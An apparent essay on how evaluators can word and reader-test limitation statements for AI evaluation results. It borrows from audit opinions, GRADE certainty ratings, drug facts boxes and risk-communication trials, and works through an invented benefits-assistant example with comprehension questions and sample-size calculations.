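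Auditors must explain the basis for each of these opinions in a separate section. If an amount in the accounts is wrong, they must state the effect in money or say that working it out isn't practicable. They modify the opinion only for "material" problems, which are those that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. This is close to the test of choosing caveats by whether they would change the decision.

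Many readers misunderstand audit reports despite their fixed wording. A clean opinion means that the auditor has reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material errors. A company can receive one even if its accounts show that it is about to run out of money. However, surveys in many countries have found that people take a clean opinion as a sign that the company is financially sound or free of fraud. Auditors have used the term "expectation gap" since the 1970s for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what an audit provides.

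Standard-setters have tried to narrow the gap by changing the audit report. Auditors now put their opinion first and must explain that reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. For listed companies, they also describe the matters that needed most attention in the audit. The gap has persisted, perhaps because many readers only check whether the opinion is clean.

Most of this research concerns clean opinions, so it doesn't show how well lay readers can tell a qualified opinion from an adverse one. The terms are unlikely to help them, because "qualified" usually means "competent" outside accounting. A minister who hears that an AI assistant received a "qualified opinion" could easily take it as praise.

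Research on clean audit opinions suggests that if evaluators introduced a standard phrase such as "no material limitations found", officials would probably read it as "safe to use", even though the evaluator meant only that the score was a fair account of the test.

### GRADE's standard sentences

Medicine has prescribed sentences that are much closer to ordinary English. GRADE is a voluntary system, though organisations that adopt it can require their own authors to follow it. Reviewers use it to rate how certain the evidence is about each effect of a treatment, and each rating has its own form of words. For a drug that seems to reduce pain, the sentences would be:

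| Certainty of the evidence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces pain. |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces pain. |
| Low | The drug may reduce pain. |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on pain. |

Evidence from randomised trials normally starts with a rating of "high", and evidence from studies that only observe patients starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict each other, leave a wide range of possible effects, or involve different patients or outcomes from the ones in question. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. Occasionally they raise it, for example when an effect is very large. They explain each change so that readers can disagree with a particular step.

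Most of these reasons have an equivalent in AI evaluation. If a test has too few questions, the range of plausible scores is wide. If a ministry relies on questions written by its own staff, its evidence is about different users from those it will serve. Leaked questions are a serious flaw in a test. A developer's launch post may leave out the tests on which its model did badly. An evaluator could use GRADE's reasons as a checklist without adopting its ratings.

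The standard sentences would transfer less well. Suppose the evaluator starts at "high" and takes off one level because claimants wrote none of the questions. The standard sentence would then be "The assistant probably answers about 78% of claimants' questions correctly." Nobody has tested the assistant on claimants' own questions, and the advisers expect accuracy to be lower on those because claimants leave out facts. The sentence would therefore be mildly reassuring even though the evidence is missing. A lower rating would change "probably answers" to "may answer", but the minister still wouldn't learn what evidence is missing or whether 78% is likely to be too high or too low.

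GRADE's ratings don't include the direction of an error, which AI evaluators often know. A regulator who reads METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview can tell that the true figure could be higher. "Probably about 16 hours" would also express uncertainty, but it wouldn't indicate the direction.

AI evaluators would also have to agree on a starting rating. Medical reviewers have a long-established ranking of study designs and often several studies of the same drug. An AI evaluator often has one test of one model version, and no agreed reason to start at "high" rather than "low".

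GRADE uses "probably" to describe how far to trust the evidence, but readers could take it to mean that a drug works for most patients. Experiments with official scales for verbal probabilities suggest that defining the word elsewhere in a report would not prevent many of these mistakes. Evaluators who borrow GRADE's sentences would need to test them on officials first.

### What AI evaluation could borrow

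The most useful idea in ISA 705 is the distinction between finding an error and being unable to check. A minister would treat "The grader passed five wrong answers" and "We did not test claimants' questions" differently, because the ministry can correct the first problem immediately but needs another test for the second. ISA 705's rule on giving the size of an error would also suit AI evaluations. It would have required the evaluator to report that the grader's mistakes had raised the score from 78 to 83 and that nobody could estimate the effect of the untested questions.

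Evaluators could not give an overall opinion as auditors do, because auditors judge accounts against detailed accounting rules, and no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a model is "capable" or "safe". Evaluators can give an opinion on a narrower claim. If a supplier tells the ministry that its assistant got at least 80 of the 100 test questions right, and the corrected figure is 78, the evaluator can give something like an adverse opinion. The minister then doesn't have to interpret a technical category.

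Prescribed wording also depends on institutions that AI evaluation mostly lacks. Auditors generally need a licence, have a legal right to the information they require, and can face penalties for a careless report. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixed wording for an adverse opinion is of little use if the company being evaluated can block the opinion's publication.

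AI results also go out of date faster. A set of accounts stays accurate for the financial year it describes, but a supplier can update a model a week after the test. The Box Commons therefore asked NIST for guidance on how often evaluators should repeat their tests and which changes should trigger a new one. As a buyer, the ministry can already require the supplier to put the model version and test date beside every score, and to withdraw the score from its documents when the version changes.

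## Writing a limitation statement and testing it on readers

Suppose a ministry is considering buying an AI assistant that answers the public's questions about benefits. This example is invented, and the system is not the housing-benefit assistant. An outside evaluator asked it 200 questions, all in English and written by the evaluator's own staff. The assistant answered 176 correctly (88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 92%). Of the 24 wrong answers, 15 showed no sign of doubt.

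The evaluator's first draft of the limitation statement is "Results may not generalise; use with caution." This would be equally true if the assistant had got 176 questions wrong. A minister reading it can't tell where the results might stop applying or what a cautious ministry would do differently.

### Rewriting the statement

The evaluator can start by stating the finding and its limit in one sentence, such as "The assistant correctly answered 176 of the 200 benefits questions that our staff wrote in English." The trial with British press offices gives some support for this approach.

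The evaluator can then add that "about 1 answer in 8 was wrong". A minister may see 88% as a good exam mark, whereas "1 in 8" reminds them that some people get wrong answers. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports that negative wording made drug side effects seem more likely in three of four scenarios, and so did using frequencies instead of percentages. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* discusses a similar effect for "1 in X", which may occur because readers can picture the one person.

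Changing "88% right" to "1 in 8 wrong" therefore makes the same result look worse, both because it describes the errors and because it uses a frequency. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) recommends mainly using percentages for personal COVID-19 risks, with a frequency for balance because it makes the risk seem higher. The effects in its surveys of 5,520 people were generally small. The evaluator can reasonably keep the 176 correct answers in the first sentence and write "about 1 answer in 8 was wrong (12%)" in the second.

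Next, give the range: "On similar questions, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%." In the experiments on unemployment figures, a plain range reduced trust only slightly, but readers may not understand it. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, gave people in the United States and Norway a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Only 27% of those who saw a margin of error chose the statement that matched it, compared with 2% of those who didn't see one. If the ministry accepts at most 1 wrong answer in 10, the report should therefore add that "this test cannot show whether the assistant meets your limit".

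A statement that reports the 15 wrong answers without any sign of doubt should also tell readers that "a confident answer can still be wrong". Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, found that labels work poorly when readers have to combine several pieces of information, so the evaluator should combine the counts for them. At least 15 in 191 of the answers without doubt, or about 1 in 13, were wrong, since at most 176 right answers also showed no doubt.

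The evaluator also expects more errors on claimants' own questions, because claimants leave out facts. Saying so stops the minister from assuming that the assistant is as likely to do better than 88% as worse. No experiment described here has tested whether readers make better decisions when they know whether a result is likely to be too high or too low, so this step is based only on judgement.

Stating what a claim is based on has better support. Holst and colleagues describe two earlier trials on COVID-19 advice in which people tended to assume that evidence was good unless the text stated its quality. When the evidence was rated as low quality, people trusted it less and thought the advice less effective. The exact label is still a matter of judgement, but "That is our judgement, and we have not measured it" is clearer than a rating such as "low confidence".

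The same tendency is a reason to write "We tested no language other than English", since a minister might otherwise assume that the score applies to Polish. Including that sentence is also mostly a matter of judgement, because the one rough check on whether silence reassures people about AI answers found no such effect.

Finally, the reader needs to know what to do. The AI experiments give this indirect support, because doubt helped people more when they had a better source to turn to. The finished statement reads:

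> The assistant correctly answered 176 of the 200 benefits questions that our staff wrote in English. About 1 answer in 8 (12%) was wrong, and the error rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. Of the 24 wrong answers, 15 showed no sign of doubt, so a confident answer can still be wrong. We expect more errors on questions that claimants write themselves, because claimants leave out facts, but we have not measured this. Until someone has tested the assistant on claimants' own questions, an adviser should check each answer before it goes to a claimant. We tested it only in English, so it should not be offered in another language without a separate test.

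### Short or complete

The first draft had seven words and this version has 125. A minister might read only the first line, which is a good reason to shorten it. Some evidence suggests that extra caveats can also make readers too doubtful. Holst and colleagues tested a plain-language description of how uncertain the evidence on glasses was. In the American sample, 37% of readers judged the uncertainty correctly from the description alone, but only 28% did when it came with a margin of error. In Norway the share fell from 53% to 37%. More of those readers thought the evidence was "very unsure", which was too pessimistic.

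The margin of error also came with a second reason for doubt, so the number of reasons may have mattered. Holst and colleagues cite a trial by Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, in which people who read about three sources of uncertainty thought a drug was less effective than people who read about two. That is the right reaction if the third source is important, but if it is a technicality, the evaluator has made the reader more cautious without good reason.

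The argument for completeness is that readers cannot allow for a problem the report leaves out. Length also does less harm if people can find what they need. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of three European medicine leaflets in which users found only 75% of the topics but understood about 90% of what they found. Better organisation may therefore help more than simpler sentences. A summary box at the top may not help. In a comparison with 80 people, readers liked one but did not find or understand more with it.

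In the statement for the ministry, the evaluator can keep every caveat that could change the purchase and move the rest to an annex. If there is room for only one sentence, it should be the one that matters most for the decision. For a launch in English, that might be "About 1 in 8 answers was wrong, and we have not tested claimants' own questions." For a launch in Polish, it is "We have not tested the assistant in Polish."

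### Numbers or words

Numbers convey a measured rate much better than words do. Yang and colleagues describe a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* likewise found that people judged risks higher, and less accurately, from words alone than from words with numbers.

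Giving a number with a verbal label is better than giving the label alone, but giving only the number can be better still. In another trial in the review, with 339 people, adding a verbal label to a numerical range raised readers' estimates for every side effect, significantly so for four of them. The evaluator should therefore avoid phrases like "fairly common (12%)" and give the number with a clear denominator. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends "10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" each year over "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the second version leaves out who the 10% are. For the same reason, the evaluator should write "12% of answers to questions that our staff wrote" rather than "a 12% error rate".

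Words are better than numbers for doubts that nobody can quantify. The evaluator doesn't know how much worse the assistant will do on claimants' questions, and explaining the reason is better than inventing a figure. Ordinary words also seem to work better than a technical scale. When Holst and colleagues combined their two trials, plain language such as "not very confident" roughly doubled the odds that readers recognised that not enough was known. The result for GRADE's official wording was inconclusive. The benefit of plain language came almost entirely from the American trial, though, because 81% of Norwegians already gave the right answer without any explicit description.

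### Informing or recommending

The main argument for giving the minister the facts and leaving the decision to them is that an evaluator knows the test but usually not the ministry's costs. Freeman and colleagues add that some readers find a persuasive message less trustworthy, and the same risk can mean very different things to different people.

The case for telling an adviser to check each answer depends partly on what a check costs. At the costs used earlier, checking pays for itself when more than 4% of answers are wrong, so the whole range of 8% to 17% supports the instruction. If each check costs £5 instead of £2, the threshold rises to 10%, which falls inside the range, and the evaluator can't be sure that the instruction is right.

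An official who has never tested an AI system may not know which precaution follows from the facts. If the evaluator refuses to give any advice, the official has to work this out without the evaluator's expertise.

The best evidence suggests a brief explanation can change decisions even when it gives no instruction. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a national trial with 2,944 people. Some read a short explanation that a drug may improve a laboratory measure, such as cholesterol, without improving health. Of these, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who did not read it. A similar explanation about the unknown risks of new drugs raised the share choosing an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*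 quotes the trial's conclusion that "nondirective explanations worked as well as directive ones".

The warning about cholesterol is close to a caveat about construct validity, since a benchmark score can also improve without the real work improving. But the warning concerned a choice between two drugs, one of which was objectively better, and a purchase is rarely that simple.

A conditional recommendation is a good compromise: "If a wrong answer could cost a claimant more than £100, have an adviser check each answer." The evaluator can be more direct about missing evidence, because the lack of any results in Polish is enough to justify "Do not offer it in Polish without a test." An evaluator who sells such tests should say so next to the advice.

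### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth, ran that trial as part of their work on the drug facts box, a one-page table of what happened to people who took a drug and people who did not. The box for Abilify as an add-on to an antidepressant shows that an extra 11% of patients had an important improvement and an extra 21% developed severe restlessness. The advertisement gave no figures for the benefit.

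In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague H. Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box. Participants were aged 35 to 70 and answered by post, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now. In one trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, an article in Dartmouth's medical magazine, reports that 70% of the 109 people who also saw the boxes recognised that one drug was much more effective, compared with 8% of the 122 who saw the standard small print. Schwartz and Woloshin report that 68% of those who saw the boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print.

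The other trial had 219 participants and covered two drugs for preventing heart disease. Of the participants given the box, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without it, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These are very large effects, but the control groups had no figures on how well the drugs worked. The trials therefore show that people can use numbers from a simple table, but they don't test whether this table is better than another way of giving the same numbers. Nearly a third of the people who saw the boxes still chose the worse heartburn drug. Schwartz and Woloshin declared a conflict of interest as co-founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

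They dropped the frequencies from the design after a later trial showed that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. This is a reason to use percentages alone in a table, even if a sentence uses "1 in 8". They also tested the writers' instructions by asking seven reviewers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to draft their own boxes.

A tested format can still fail to become a standard. An FDA advisory committee recommended the box in 2009, but the agency later said it needed another three to five years to decide. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a later review that Woloshin co-wrote, still argues for it.

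The box's most useful feature for AI results may be its second column. A minister cannot tell whether 12% is a bad error rate without knowing how often the ministry's advisers are wrong. A similar table for the invented assistant would expose that gap:

| | Assistant | Advisers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to 200 English questions written by staff | 12% | Not tested |
| Wrong answers with no sign of doubt | 7.5% | Not tested |
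| Wrong answers to claimants' own questions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wrong answers in other languages | Not tested | Not tested |

The assistant may be an improvement if advisers get 20% of the same questions wrong, but it could do a lot of harm if they get only 2% wrong. The evaluator could estimate the advisers' error rate by giving a sample of the questions to advisers who have not seen the answers.

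### Labels for AI results

AI evaluation does not seem to have an equivalent of the 2009 trials. The nearest proposals are Evaluation Cards and the "AI nutrition labels" of Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The labels summarise how AI models affect their users, and link to the underlying conversations so that readers can check the evidence. They are meant for people such as parents, teachers, doctors and policymakers, who seldom consult technical papers or rankings.

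ImpactBench tests ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and uses another AI model to judge them. Most expert reviewers agreed with that judge in 83.3% of the cases they checked. This is useful evidence about the scores, but a parent could still misread a label even if every score on it were correct.

For example, the models avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations, in which simulated users had instructions to push the model towards a failure. Without that context, a reader might conclude that nearly half of ordinary conversations with AI are harmful. A label would need a phrase like "in tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour" in the same sentence as the number.

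For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues instead asked interviewees which information they could not work without. The answers help a designer choose what to include, but they do not show what readers conclude from the finished card. The summary box in the leaflet study was popular but ineffective, which is a reason not to rely on preferences.

### Questions, decisions and versions

An evaluator can start by testing the wording on a handful of readers. Holst and colleagues first showed their summaries to seven people, revised the text and then interviewed three more. Freeman and colleagues interviewed between four and eight members of the public in each round while developing their designs. The evaluator asks people to read the statement and explain it in their own words, then rewrites whatever they misunderstood.

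Comprehension questions come next. Asking "Was this clear?" mostly measures politeness, so each question should be able to expose a particular mistake:

| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| If the assistant sounds certain, is its answer always right? | No | Taking confidence as proof |
| How accurate is the assistant in Polish? | Nobody has tested it | Applying the English score to other languages |
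| Will claimants' own questions produce more errors than the test, fewer or about the same? | Probably more | Treating the score as a forecast |
| Could as many as 15 in 100 answers to similar questions be wrong? | Yes | Ignoring the range |

The evaluator should check each answer separately, because a good average can hide a failure on the point that matters most. Yang and colleagues describe a test on 710 people of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. About 98% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. The ministry might accept 80% of readers understanding the range but want 95% to understand the sentence about other languages.

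The questions need a trial run too, because a question that most readers can already answer leaves little room to show improvement. In the study by Holst and colleagues, 81% of Norwegians gave the right answer without help. Translation can also change what a test measures. The Norwegian text left out that glasses might cause falls by reducing vision, and only 14% of Norwegians understood how certain the evidence on harm was, compared with 31% of Americans. The researchers think the omission is the most likely reason for the difference.

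People who understand a statement may still make the wrong decision, so the evaluator also needs a decision task. It could ask readers whether the ministry should launch the assistant to the public in Polish next month, and whether advisers should continue a trial in English in which they check every answer themselves. The statement gives good reason to reject the launch but not the trial. Readers who approve both have missed the limitation, and readers who reject both have become too suspicious of the whole report. The evaluator has to agree on the right answers with the ministry before anyone sees the results.

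A good score on such a task is only a partial success. Yang and colleagues found no study showing that better medicine leaflets reduced medication errors or hospital admissions. The ministry should therefore also look at its real decisions later.

To find out whether the new statement is better than "Results may not generalise; use with caution", the evaluator can randomly assign readers to one or the other and ask everyone the same questions. The evaluator should choose the most important question in advance, because one of ten comparisons may show a large difference by chance. If the evaluator wants to learn which change made the difference, the versions should differ in only one respect, such as whether they include the range.

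### How many readers

Medicine leaflets in Europe are traditionally tested on small groups of readers. In one study in the review by Yang and colleagues, a message passed if at least 16 of 20 readers understood it. Such a test is a cheap way to find bad wording, but passing it is only weak evidence that most readers will understand the message. A message that only 60% of all readers would understand has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that 80% would understand has about a 37% chance of failing.

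To estimate the share of readers who understand a statement, the evaluator needs a larger group. If the true share is about 80% and the evaluator wants a 95% margin of error of 8 points, the calculation is:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.08² ≈ 96

About 96 readers are enough to report "80%, give or take 8 points". A margin of 4 points would take four times as many readers.

Comparing two versions takes more people, because chance affects both groups. Suppose 60% understand the old wording and the evaluator hopes that 75% will understand the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readers per version is:

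n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 150

The comparison therefore needs about 300 readers in total. If the new wording raises understanding only to 67.5%, half the improvement, the comparison needs about 1,280 readers (640 per version).

Holst and colleagues ended up with 71 to 101 readers per version in each country. In the American trial, the estimated gain from plain language was 16 points, but the confidence interval ran from about 4 to 29. They excluded 187 of their 730 American participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too fast. An evaluator who uses a similar online panel and wants 150 usable answers per version should recruit about 200 people for each.

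### When there are only a few decision-makers

A ministry may have only five people who could approve the purchase, which is too few for a large sample, but they are still the most valuable readers to test. If one official in three would misread a sentence, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. Five interviews will therefore probably reveal a common misreading, though they can't measure how common it is.

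The evaluator can use a larger group of other people for the counting. Procurement staff in other ministries or local councils are better substitutes than students, since they make similar decisions and often have as little training in AI testing. The interviews with the five officials then serve as a check. If the officials misunderstand the same phrases as the larger group, the larger group's results are more believable. If they make different mistakes, the evaluator should first fix the wording that caused them, even if the larger group understood the statement well.

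An evaluator who has a complete list of a small readership also needs a smaller sample. If 40 officials will receive the report, a random sample of 29 gives the same 8-point margin as 96 people from a large population. The result describes only those 40 officials, so it will be less useful after an election or a reorganisation.

Another option is to ask every official the same two or three questions after each report and pool the answers over a year. The results have to give the number of officials as well as the number of answers, because ten answers from one official show how only one reader understood the reports. Officials may also learn which answers are expected, so later scores could improve even if the wording does not.

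The evaluator can also ask each of the five readers to write the one-line briefing they would send to the minister. If four of them write only "88% accurate", the limitation needs to move into the same sentence as the number, even if all five answered every comprehension question correctly.
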